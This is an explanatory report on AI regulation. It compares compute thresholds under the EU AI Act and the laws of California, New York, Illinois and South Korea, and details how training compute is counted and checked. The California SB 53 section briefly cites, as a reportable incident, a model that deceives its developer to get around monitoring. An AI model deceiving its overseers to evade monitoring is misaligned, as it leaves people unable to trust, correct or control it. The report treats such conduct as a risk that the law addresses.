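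Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says a new government clause from the same month would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Such a power could work without a threshold, because ministers could decide case by case which companies to examine. This would be more flexible than a fixed number, but developers would find it harder to predict whether they would be inspected.

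### The prime minister's guardrails

On 30 November 2026 Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI was at a "tipping point". Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute believed, though it was not certain, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them. Burnham was particularly concerned about AI that builds better AI without people involved.

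Burnham called for international agreement on four guardrails, set out in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. People should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good. These aims are broad, and somebody would still have to decide which models they apply to and what experts should check.

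Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at its November 2027 summit, under Britain's presidency. Donald Trump, the US president, has dismissed the need for international guardrails. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami.

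## How do existing laws use compute thresholds?

The European Union, South Korea and several US states use training compute to decide which AI developers owe extra duties. The EU has two thresholds, 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, and lets developers contest the legal category each threshold indicates. The US states and South Korea use 10^26 FLOP. The state laws also take account of the developer's revenue, while South Korea adds conditions about the system itself.

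### The EU's indicator for general-purpose models

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model does not include a compute threshold, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) give one. Under the guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

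The European Commission chose 10^23 because developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data. The Act's preamble treats a billion parameters, combined with such training, as a sign of generality. The Commission had earlier proposed 10^22, based partly on smaller models that academic groups and non-profits built purely for research. It later decided that these were not typical of the models the Act is meant to cover.

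The output condition excludes many large but specialised models. A weather model trained with 10^24 FLOP doesn't meet the indicator because it generates neither language nor pictures from text. A model trained with the same compute only to transcribe speech meets the indicator because it produces text, but the Commission would not treat it as general-purpose if transcription is all it does well.

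The same reasoning might help the publisher whose harmless translation model was trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the model could only translate, the publisher could argue that it was not general-purpose. The EU's higher threshold, which covers only general-purpose models, would then not apply.

The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so a developer that ignores the indicator is taking a risk.

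Providers, the Act's term for the companies that put models on the EU market under their own names, have several duties for every general-purpose model. They must:

- keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, when it asks;
- give information to companies that build products on the model;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
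- publish a summary of the content used for training;
- appoint a representative in the EU if they are based elsewhere.

Providers of free and open-source models can be exempt from the requirements to provide documentation and appoint a representative, but not from those on copyright and training content. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

### The presumption of systemic risk

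The EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has these capabilities unless the provider shows otherwise.

The compute threshold is fixed, but the legal test behind it changes as models improve. The European Commission says that high-impact capabilities do not refer to a fixed level of ability. GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, was among the most advanced models when OpenAI released it in 2023. By Epoch's estimate, xAI's Grok-3 used about 22 times as much in 2025. A new model trained with GPT-4's compute would still trigger the presumption of high-impact capabilities, but its provider would have a much better case for rebutting it.

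### Notification within two weeks

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, whichever comes first. The Commission expects providers to estimate total training compute before the main pre-training run begins.

Suppose a company calculates on 1 March that a model will need 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and plans to start training in May. It must notify the Commission by 15 March, before the model exists. If it had expected to use 8 × 10^24 FLOP, it would not have to notify anyone yet, but it would still have to monitor its compute, including any further training after release, in case the total later passed 10^25 FLOP.

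The notification must give the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain how the provider calculated it, so that the AI Office can check both the estimate and the method.

Compute plays a larger role in notification than the AI Act might suggest. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the duty to notify applies to models with high-impact capabilities, however a provider establishes that they have them. But the Commission has not yet specified other measures of these capabilities in a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation the AI Act allows it to make. Until it does, according to the guidelines, the only triggers for notification are the compute threshold and certain large modifications to models that already have high-impact capabilities.

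This leaves a gap in the notification requirement. A company might use 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model that equals the best in the world. On the Commission's reading, the model would belong in the systemic-risk class and its provider would have the corresponding duties, but the provider would not have to notify the Commission.

### Contesting the presumption

A provider that disagrees with the classification can submit arguments with its notification. It has to show that, because of its specific characteristics, the model exceptionally does not present systemic risks. The most direct way is to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

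If the model has not been trained yet, the provider can use forecasts of its test scores, such as extrapolations from smaller models. The European Commission also strongly advises providers to describe the model's size, training data, techniques and expected use of tools. The Commission then considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, so a provider at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP starts in a better position than one at 2 × 10^26.

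A provider cannot use safeguards to argue that its model falls outside the systemic-risk class. For example, a company might train a model that can help design a biological weapon, then teach it to refuse such requests. The Commission would still put the model in the systemic-risk class, because the risk exists and the provider has to keep managing it. The refusals could count towards the provider's duty to reduce that risk.

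Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and let it respond. Article 52 sets no deadline for the final decision, and the duties for systemic-risk models still apply while the provider waits. If the Commission accepts the arguments, those duties end when it informs the provider. If it rejects them, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition for classification.

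After acceptance, the provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially or if it learns that the original information was seriously wrong, and the Commission can reverse its decision.

### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can also classify a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. It can do this on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The Commission must use the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act and find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

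Out-Law's *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* lists several of these criteria: the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, the amount of compute and the number of registered users. The European Commission adds that a model's autonomy or ability to use tools can be decisive. A small general-purpose model that can plan and carry out a cyberattack without supervision could therefore be a candidate.

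The provider's duties begin when the Commission informs it of the designation. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but it must give objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

The Commission can also designate a model whose provider failed to give a required notification. The duties then date from when the model met the condition for classification, and the provider may be fined for failing to notify.

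More detailed rules on designation may take some time. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported in February that an internal Commission document had lowered the priority of the criteria for designating models that year. The Commission can designate models without those rules, but their absence leaves a developer whose model was trained with just under 10^25 FLOP with less guidance on whether the Commission might designate it.

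### The duties that follow

Providers of models with systemic risk have four main duties on top of those for all general-purpose models. They must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; track and report serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and misuse. Systemic risks include help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

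These duties continue throughout the model's life. The European Commission counts everything the provider does to a model after the start of the main pre-training run, including later updates, as part of the same model. A company that releases an improved version every two months would normally update its assessment of one model rather than assess six new models a year.

Providers can show compliance by following the Commission's voluntary Code of Practice. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories. Meta did not sign. A provider that does not follow the code must show that its own methods are adequate.

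A technical standard could give providers more legal certainty than the code. Under the Act, a provider that follows a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission had not yet requested any such standards for general-purpose models.

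### What changed in 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the EU AI Act in July 2026, partly because delays to standards had made compliance harder than legislators expected. Its best-known change postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

The regulation did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models or change the procedure for classifying them. The AI Act Service Desk's text, which includes the 2026 amendments, shows no changes to Article 51, and Article 52 is also unchanged. The 10^25 threshold, the two-week deadline and the right to contest the presumption all remain.

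The main change for these developers is who supervises the products they build on their own models. According to Mondaq, the regulation makes the AI Office solely responsible for supervising most of them. A company that trains a language model and sells a chatbot based on it will therefore generally deal with the AI Office about both. If another company builds a chatbot on the same model, national authorities will usually supervise that chatbot.

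On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties that had applied since August 2025. It can now demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, and order a provider to reduce risks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that the Commission can also restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn from the market. The AI Office still intends to begin with informal discussions and use these powers if those discussions fail.

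The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The percentage determines the maximum for any company with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Some requests asked about security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training content nor taken part in informal discussions with the office.

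*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The Commission has limited staff for this work. A Commission official told Soares in July that the AI Office had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed hiring another 38 people for enforcement.

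### How many models exceed 10^25 FLOP?

Reported counts of models above the EU threshold range from 12 to more than 30. Epoch AI's list contains 33 models that it estimates used at least 10^25 FLOP. They come from 12 developers, which may explain the lower figure. Epoch identified another 22 models that it thinks are probably below the threshold but cannot confidently rule out.

The list's newest entries are from mid-2025. It includes Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, but none of their successors, so the current total is almost certainly higher.

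Many of the estimates are also rough. Epoch rates nine of the 33 as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. Epoch can calculate compute fairly directly when a developer publishes the number of parameters and the amount of training data. When a developer publishes neither, Epoch often has to estimate compute from the model's test scores, using the relationship between scores and compute in models for which it has both.

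When Epoch tested its estimates on models with known compute, they were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch used test scores to estimate that Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3 Opus was trained with 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Dividing that by 2.2 gives about 7 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. Regulators can avoid some of this uncertainty by demanding the developer's records.

The list also can't show how many models the European Commission currently treats as having systemic risk. One of the 33, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, was still in training when Epoch counted it. Inflection-2 is listed at exactly 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, but the Act's presumption applies only above that figure. The Commission also gives providers until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025. This covers most of the models on Epoch's list.

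Only two models on the list are estimated to exceed the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. xAI's Grok-3 is estimated at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and Claude Opus 4 has a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch AI identifies Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26. Epoch AI had earlier projected that around 30 models would exceed that level by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

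### The US federal order

President Biden introduced the 10^26 threshold in Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. The order required companies to tell the federal government about their plans to train models above that threshold, how they protected the models' weights, and the results of their safety tests. It applied regardless of a company's revenue and did not require companies to get permission to train or release these models.

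The order set a much lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses. The protein-design model ESM3, which was trained with about 10^24 FLOP, would have been well above it. A lower threshold for one type of data is a simple way to cover specialised models, but lawmakers have to know in advance which types are dangerous.

Companies also had to report any very large computing cluster, which the order defined partly by a capacity of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations.

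President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day in office. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists the order, marked as revoked, alongside the EU's threshold, which is in force. No federal law has replaced the 10^26 reporting rule, but states have adopted the same figure.

### California

California's SB 53, which has applied since 1 January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and places some duties on anyone who trains one. Before or when releasing a new frontier model, the developer must publish a report on matters such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

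Such an incident can occur without an injury, for example when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. The deception counts if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The heaviest duties apply only to large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. These companies must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. They must also summarize for the state the risks of using their models internally. Each violation can cost them up to $1 million. The law protects certain employees who report dangers.

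Unlike EU law, SB 53 has no procedure for contesting a classification or designating a smaller model. A developer can't escape the definition by showing that its model performs poorly, and the state can't extend the definition to a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, even if that model performs unusually well. This makes the category easier to apply, but the legislature has to change the law to correct the threshold's errors.

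### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also combines a 10^26 compute threshold with a revenue condition of $500 million. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. The state has opened registration for these developers.

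If a company covered by both laws discovered a reportable incident at noon on 1 March, it would have until noon on 4 March to inform New York but until 16 March to inform California, unless the danger was imminent.

Illinois's SB 315 uses the same 10^26 threshold and also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028 and add an outside check that California's SB 53 lacks, since that law relies largely on what developers publish or report about themselves.

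### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. Under its implementing decree, the safety duties apply to a system only if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^26 FLOP, it uses the most advanced AI technology, and it poses a risk of broad and serious effects on people's lives, safety or fundamental rights.

A system must meet every condition of this threshold, so dangerous models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP fall outside it. The conditions other than compute also require judgement, which removes some of the certainty a number is supposed to provide.

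Companies whose systems meet all the conditions must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. These duties apply regardless of revenue. The government has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year.

### The thresholds compared

| Law | Training compute | Revenue condition | Main duties | Date of effect |
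|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Above 10^23 FLOP, as an indicator | None | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Above 10^25 FLOP, as a rebuttable presumption | None | Notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
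| US Executive Order 14110 | Above 10^26 operations; 10^23 for mainly biological data | None | Reports to the federal government | October 2023; revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations | Over $500 million for the heaviest duties | Model reports and incident reports; safety frameworks for large developers | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Above 10^26 operations | Over $500 million | Safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
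| Illinois SB 315 | Above 10^26 operations | Audits for large developers only | Annual independent audits, among other duties | Start of 2027; audits from 2028 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 FLOP, plus other conditions | None | Risk assessment and reduction, incident monitoring | 22 January 2026 |

The same general-purpose model can have different legal consequences in different places. If a company with $2 billion in revenue trained a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, it would have to notify the European Commission and either accept the systemic-risk duties or contest them. The model would, however, be below the American and Korean thresholds.

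If a start-up with $80 million in revenue trained a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the EU would presume systemic risk regardless of the company's size. In California the start-up would have to publish a report on the model and report critical incidents, but would not have to publish a safety framework. In South Korea its obligations would depend on whether the system also met the conditions on technology and risk.

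## How should training compute be counted?

A developer can estimate training compute from a model's design and training data, or from the chips that trained it. Both methods are simple multiplication, but deciding which operations to count is harder and can determine whether a model exceeds the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold.

The European Commission included counting rules in an annex to its 2025 guidelines. That October, its science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), published six studies by outside experts, including *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025). The experts' work informed the guidelines, but they disagree with the Commission on several points. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, set out its members' approach in a 2024 *Issue Brief*.

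### Counting from the model's design

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In a dense transformer, a common type of language model, every parameter helps to process every token. For these models the usual formula is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. In the forward pass, when the model makes a prediction, it multiplies each parameter by an incoming value and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. The training program then compares the prediction with the right answer and works backwards through the model. This backward pass takes about four more operations per parameter, two to trace the error to earlier parts of the model and two to work out how the parameter should change.

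If a developer freezes some parameters, for example while adding image recognition to a finished language model, the last two operations are unnecessary for those parameters, so the 6 becomes a 4.

The formula leaves out most of the computation used for attention, the process by which a model relates each token in a text to the others. This computation grows with the length of the text. Erben and colleagues recommend a more detailed formula for models trained mainly on texts of more than 100,000 tokens.

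The European Commission limits the simple formula to "large" dense models, but its definition of large excludes almost no models. A model qualifies if it has significantly more parameters than one-twelfth of the number of tokens in its input. For an input of a million tokens, that threshold is only about 83,000 parameters, and modern language models have hundreds of millions or more. The condition therefore does not identify the models for which attention matters.

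### Counting from the hardware

The other method multiplies four numbers:

training compute = chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. For language models it is usually between 20% and 60%, because chips spend time waiting for data or for the results of earlier calculations.

The European Commission gives the example of an unnamed model with one billion parameters, whose developer reported 370,000 hours of training on NVIDIA H100 chips. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second. At an assumed 50% utilisation, the total is about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Without a measured utilisation rate, the estimate could vary by a factor of three, from 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP at 20% utilisation to 7.9 × 10^23 at 60%.

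The hardware method works for both standard and unusual training techniques, as long as the developer controls the chips. But it cannot separate operations that a law counts from those it excludes. It also misses work done on other companies' chips, such as a rival's model generating text that the developer buys. If two jobs share a chip, current tools cannot measure each job's utilisation.

The Frontier Model Forum considers the design method more precise and often preferable. Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the hardware method for regulation, because it is simple and reveals less about a company's proprietary techniques. The Commission accepts either method.

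### Llama 3.1 405B, counted both ways

Llama 3.1 405B is a dense language model with 405 billion parameters that Meta released in 2024. Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the design method gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues compare this with a more detailed calculation that includes attention and gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP. The difference is small because only about 5% of the training used very long texts.

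Meta used 16,384 H100s, which could perform about 1.6 × 10^19 operations per second at full speed. At an assumed utilisation of 40%, they would perform 5.6 × 10^23 operations a day and reach 3.8 × 10^25 in 68 days. If the run took 80 days at the same utilisation, the hardware estimate would be about 4.5 × 10^25, 18% higher than the simple design estimate.

Attention would explain a little over a third of that gap. A small error in the utilisation rate could explain the rest, since the hardware estimate would match the detailed design estimate if the true rate were 36%. The chips might also have spent time on training that the developer later abandoned. Hardware failures are a less likely explanation, since they reduced utilisation by only an estimated 1% during Llama 3's training, even though they occurred about every three hours.

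Recomputation can create a larger gap. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and calculate them again during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass would add two operations per parameter per token, raising the count from 6 to 8. The Commission and the Forum both exclude this extra work because it does not make the model more capable. A hardware estimate will include it if "utilisation" covers every operation the chips performed, rather than only those the model needed.

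Developers often calculate utilisation from the model's design and the number of tokens processed per second. When they do, the two methods share some information, so agreement between them mainly confirms the number of chips and the length of the run.

For 23 models with enough published information to use both methods, the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Llama 3.1 405B is well above 10^25 on any of these estimates, but a model at 8 × 10^24 by one method could be at 1.1 × 10^25 by the other.

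Erben and colleagues would require developers to report both estimates and would use their average to determine whether a model meets the threshold. They recommend the geometric mean in the main text of their study but the harmonic mean, which is slightly lower, in the annex. For estimates of 7.2 × 10^24 and 1.44 × 10^25, the geometric mean is just above the EU threshold and the harmonic mean is just below it.

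### What belongs in the total

The European Commission has two definitions of training compute, so the same model can have two different official totals. For the 10^23 threshold, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to changes in the model's parameters, while for the 10^25 threshold it generally counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

Erben and colleagues use a narrower test for the higher threshold. They count an operation if it directly changes the final model's parameters, or if it creates training material that depends on the model's current state. They also include post-training, which co-author Heim had earlier proposed leaving out. Post-training accounted for about 20% of the compute behind DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model.

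| Item | European Commission, for 10^25 | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded runs | Exclude if they only taught the developers something | Exclude | Exclude |
| Generating synthetic data | Include unless the data are public | Exclude if other models could reuse the data | No specific rule |
| Teacher model in distillation | Exclude its training | Exclude its training, include its work for the student | No specific rule |
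| Reinforcement learning | No separate rule; general rule applies | Include practice that depends on the model's current state | No specific rule |
| Merged models | Include the training of all the merged parameters | Count a shared base once and add the rest; a different rule for some mixtures | Include everything if the parts are then trained together |
| Sparse models | No separate rule; count operations performed | Count active parameters only | May ignore the small calculations that choose which parts to use |
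| Low-precision arithmetic | Count every operation equally | Count every operation equally | Count every operation equally |
| Modification by another company | New provider if it adds more than a third of the original compute | Add the original and new compute together | No specific rule |

### Synthetic data and discarded work

Synthetic data are training examples that an AI model generated. The AI Act's preamble counts the compute used to generate them. Erben and colleagues would exclude that compute when the data are reusable, partly because an auditor may be unable to tell which model produced a piece of text or how much compute the model used.

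Under the European Commission's rule, the compute used to generate private synthetic data counts, including compute for examples the developer rejects. If a model generates 100 answers and the developer trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed them to find those ten. Compute for an experiment that produces no usable data does not count.

Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 200 billion parameters on 7 trillion tokens. The design formula gives 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Some of the training text came from another model, with 400 billion parameters, which the developer used to generate 3 trillion tokens before discarding half. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, or about two operations per parameter, so generating all 3 trillion added 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

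| What counts | Total FLOP | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Training only | 8.4 × 10^24 | No |
| Training and the text the developer kept | 9.6 × 10^24 | No |
| Training and all the generated text | 1.08 × 10^25 | Yes |

Erben and colleagues would use the first total, and the Commission would use the last. On a literal reading of the guidelines, the developer could get back below the threshold by publishing the synthetic data, although the model would be the same. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because such data may be impossible to distinguish from other public data.

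### Teachers and practice

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate a more capable "teacher". None of the published rules would add the compute used to train the teacher to the student's total. A student trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore stay below the EU threshold even if its teacher was trained with 5 × 10^25.

In distillation, a student model is trained on a teacher model's outputs. Erben and colleagues would count the teacher's forward passes when those outputs are "soft labels", the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token. They treat soft labels as specific to the student's training, unlike ordinary synthetic text. This distinction is not very convincing, because a developer could save a teacher's probabilities for a fixed set of texts and use them to train another student. Erben and colleagues say that distillation needs further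 work.

Reinforcement learning raises a similar problem. A model attempts a task many times, and the training program changes the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The attempts can use far more compute than the parameter changes. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and only 10^11 to train on it. Erben and colleagues would count both, because the value of the moves depended on how well the program was playing at the time.

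A language model uses about two operations per parameter to generate a token and six to train on it. If the developer kept only one attempt in ten for training, generation would take about 20 operations per parameter for every six used in training. The European Commission's general rule appears to count all of this compute, but its guidelines exclude the compute used to train a separate reward model, which scores the attempts.

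Some post-training uses so little compute that counting it would make no practical difference. For a 405-billion-parameter version of Tülu, an openly documented language model, one technique for teaching it which answers people prefer took roughly 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with about 4 × 10^25 for the original training. Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed records for techniques that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asked for those records.

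### Sparse, merged and low-precision models

A sparse model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Many are "mixtures of experts", which send each token to a few specialised parts of the network. Suppose a developer trains a sparse model with 600 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active for each token, on 15 trillion tokens. Counting only the active parameters gives 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, while counting all of them gives 5.4 × 10^25.

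The lower figure is a better estimate of the operations performed. The European Commission's simple formula uses the total number of parameters, but it applies only to dense models. For a sparse model, a developer would need to work out the operations in each pass.

There is less agreement about how to count compute for models that developers build from existing ones. Suppose a developer combines three models, each trained separately with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, into a mixture of experts. Under the Commission's rule, the developer would count the training of all three, for a total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest, on the grounds that combining models doesn't necessarily create new abilities. They acknowledge that developers could use their rule to hide compute.

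If the developer instead averaged the parameters of the three models to make one, Erben and colleagues would add up the training compute of all three, counting any shared starting model once. The Frontier Model Forum counts all the compute if the developer trains the combined model further. It does not add up the compute of separate models that work side by side, such as a chatbot and its safety filter.

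Low-precision arithmetic uses shorter, less exact numbers. Halving the length of the numbers typically doubles a chip's speed. The Commission, the JRC study and the Forum all count each operation equally, whatever its precision, which keeps the design method simple. But with the hardware method, the developer must use the chip's peak speed for the precision used in training. Using the 16-bit speed for training done in 8-bit arithmetic would give only about half the true total.

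Erben and colleagues seem to depart from equal counting for experimental models that replace most multiplications with much simpler operations. They suggest that the 6 in the design formula could fall to as little as 0.16 for these models, which would reduce the total for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B from 3.8 × 10^25 to about 10^24 FLOP. But they derive 0.16 from energy savings rather than a count of operations, so it is a questionable basis for a FLOP total.

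### Modification by another company

Many companies adapt models that somebody else trained. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The new provider's duties for documentation, copyright and training content cover only the modification. If the original model had systemic risk, the new provider must also notify the Commission and meet the duties for models with systemic risk.

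If the company cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold for modifying a systemic-risk model becomes a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A company that used 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify a model of Llama's size would become a provider only if it could not find out or estimate the original model's compute.

The one-third rule can also leave a model unreported. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2.4 × 10^24. The combined total is 1.04 × 10^25, but the addition is only 30% of the original, so the second company would not normally become a provider. Erben and colleagues would base notification on the combined total.

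A modification that uses little compute can also change a model substantially. In one experiment, researchers raised a small model's score on a school mathematics test from 45% to 68% using about 2% as much compute as its original training.

In another of the JRC studies, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose looking at changes in behaviour instead. A tester could compare the original and modified models' scores across a range of abilities, or their answers to individual questions. Comparing individual answers can reveal changes that an average hides, for example if a model gets better at chemistry and worse at history by the same amount.

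Such testing is expensive, so Pacchiardi and colleagues would also allow proxies, such as the amount of compute or data used for the modification, if experiments first showed that the proxies predicted changes in behaviour. They do not say how much change should make a model new, because they consider that a legal and policy question.

### Checking a reported total

Developers report their own training compute totals. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the EU, the US and the UK had not set up any independent technical way to check them.

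An auditor with access to a developer's records could repeat both calculations. The design method requires the number of active parameters and training tokens for each phase. The hardware method requires the number and type of chips, the hours of use, the precision and the utilisation. The auditor would often have to rely on summaries, because a cluster of 100,000 chips has a hardware failure about every half hour and produces too many individual logs to manage.

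Erben and colleagues suggest that if the two estimates differ by more than a factor of ten, this should be treated as evidence of non-compliance. This test would catch only very large errors. A developer could report 9 × 10^24 FLOP by one method and 4 × 10^25 by the other and stay within the limit. A dishonest developer could also invent figures that agree.

A developer would find it harder to falsify records kept by another company. Cloud providers already record which chips a customer rents and for how long, mainly for billing. These records can give an upper limit on the compute available for training. But around 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and EU regulators may struggle to obtain their records. A developer could also split its work between several providers. Some developers own their data centres or belong to the same company as the cloud provider, which makes the records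 less independent.

Software can help distinguish AI training from other computing work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that classifiers identified training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using signals such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against developers who try to disguise their work. Electricity records can also reveal a large computing job, but on their own they cannot show whether the job was training a language model or simulating the climate.

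A tamper-resistant meter on each chip would provide stronger evidence. The H100 already has counters that track operations, but its engineers designed them to find faults rather than to support legal inspection. Developing secure meters would take an estimated 18 months to four years, and installing them widely would take about four more years.

Regulators could also look for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, although a better training method would produce the same pattern as a false report. Employees may know the real figure, and EU law protects whistleblowers who report breaches of the AI Act.

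### A realistic margin of error

The European Commission allows providers an error of up to 30% of the total they report. That is realistic for a developer with good records, since simple and detailed estimates based on the design of Llama 3.1 405B differ by only about 6%. The margin also allows for errors in estimates made before training, when the developer must predict how long the run will take and how efficiently the chips will work. Estimates by outsiders who have to guess some of the figures can differ by a factor of two.

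Under the 30% rule, a report of 9 × 10^24 FLOP is acceptable if the true total is between 6.3 × 10^24 and 1.17 × 10^25. Under the guidelines, whether a developer must notify the Commission depends on the developer's estimate, so a model could be above the 10^25 FLOP threshold even though the error in its estimate was acceptable. A stricter rule could require notification whenever the top of the range exceeded the threshold, but it would also cover more models whose true total was below it.

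The Frontier Model Forum's tolerance is narrower. It lets developers leave out minor operations if together they change the total by less than 5%, but it does not allow for errors in the number of training tokens or the utilisation of the chips.

### The missing standard

Erben and colleagues reported in 2025 that there was no standardised method for measuring training compute across different types of models and training. The Commission's annex and the Forum's brief are the nearest substitutes, but neither is a formal technical standard. It is unclear whether a standards committee has since started drafting one.

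A standard could define how to calculate training compute, even if it left some legal disputes unresolved. It could require developers to report separate compute totals for pre-training, synthetic data generation, reinforcement learning and the teacher model used in distillation, each with its measurement uncertainty. EU officials could then count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, while another country could use the same records and exclude it.

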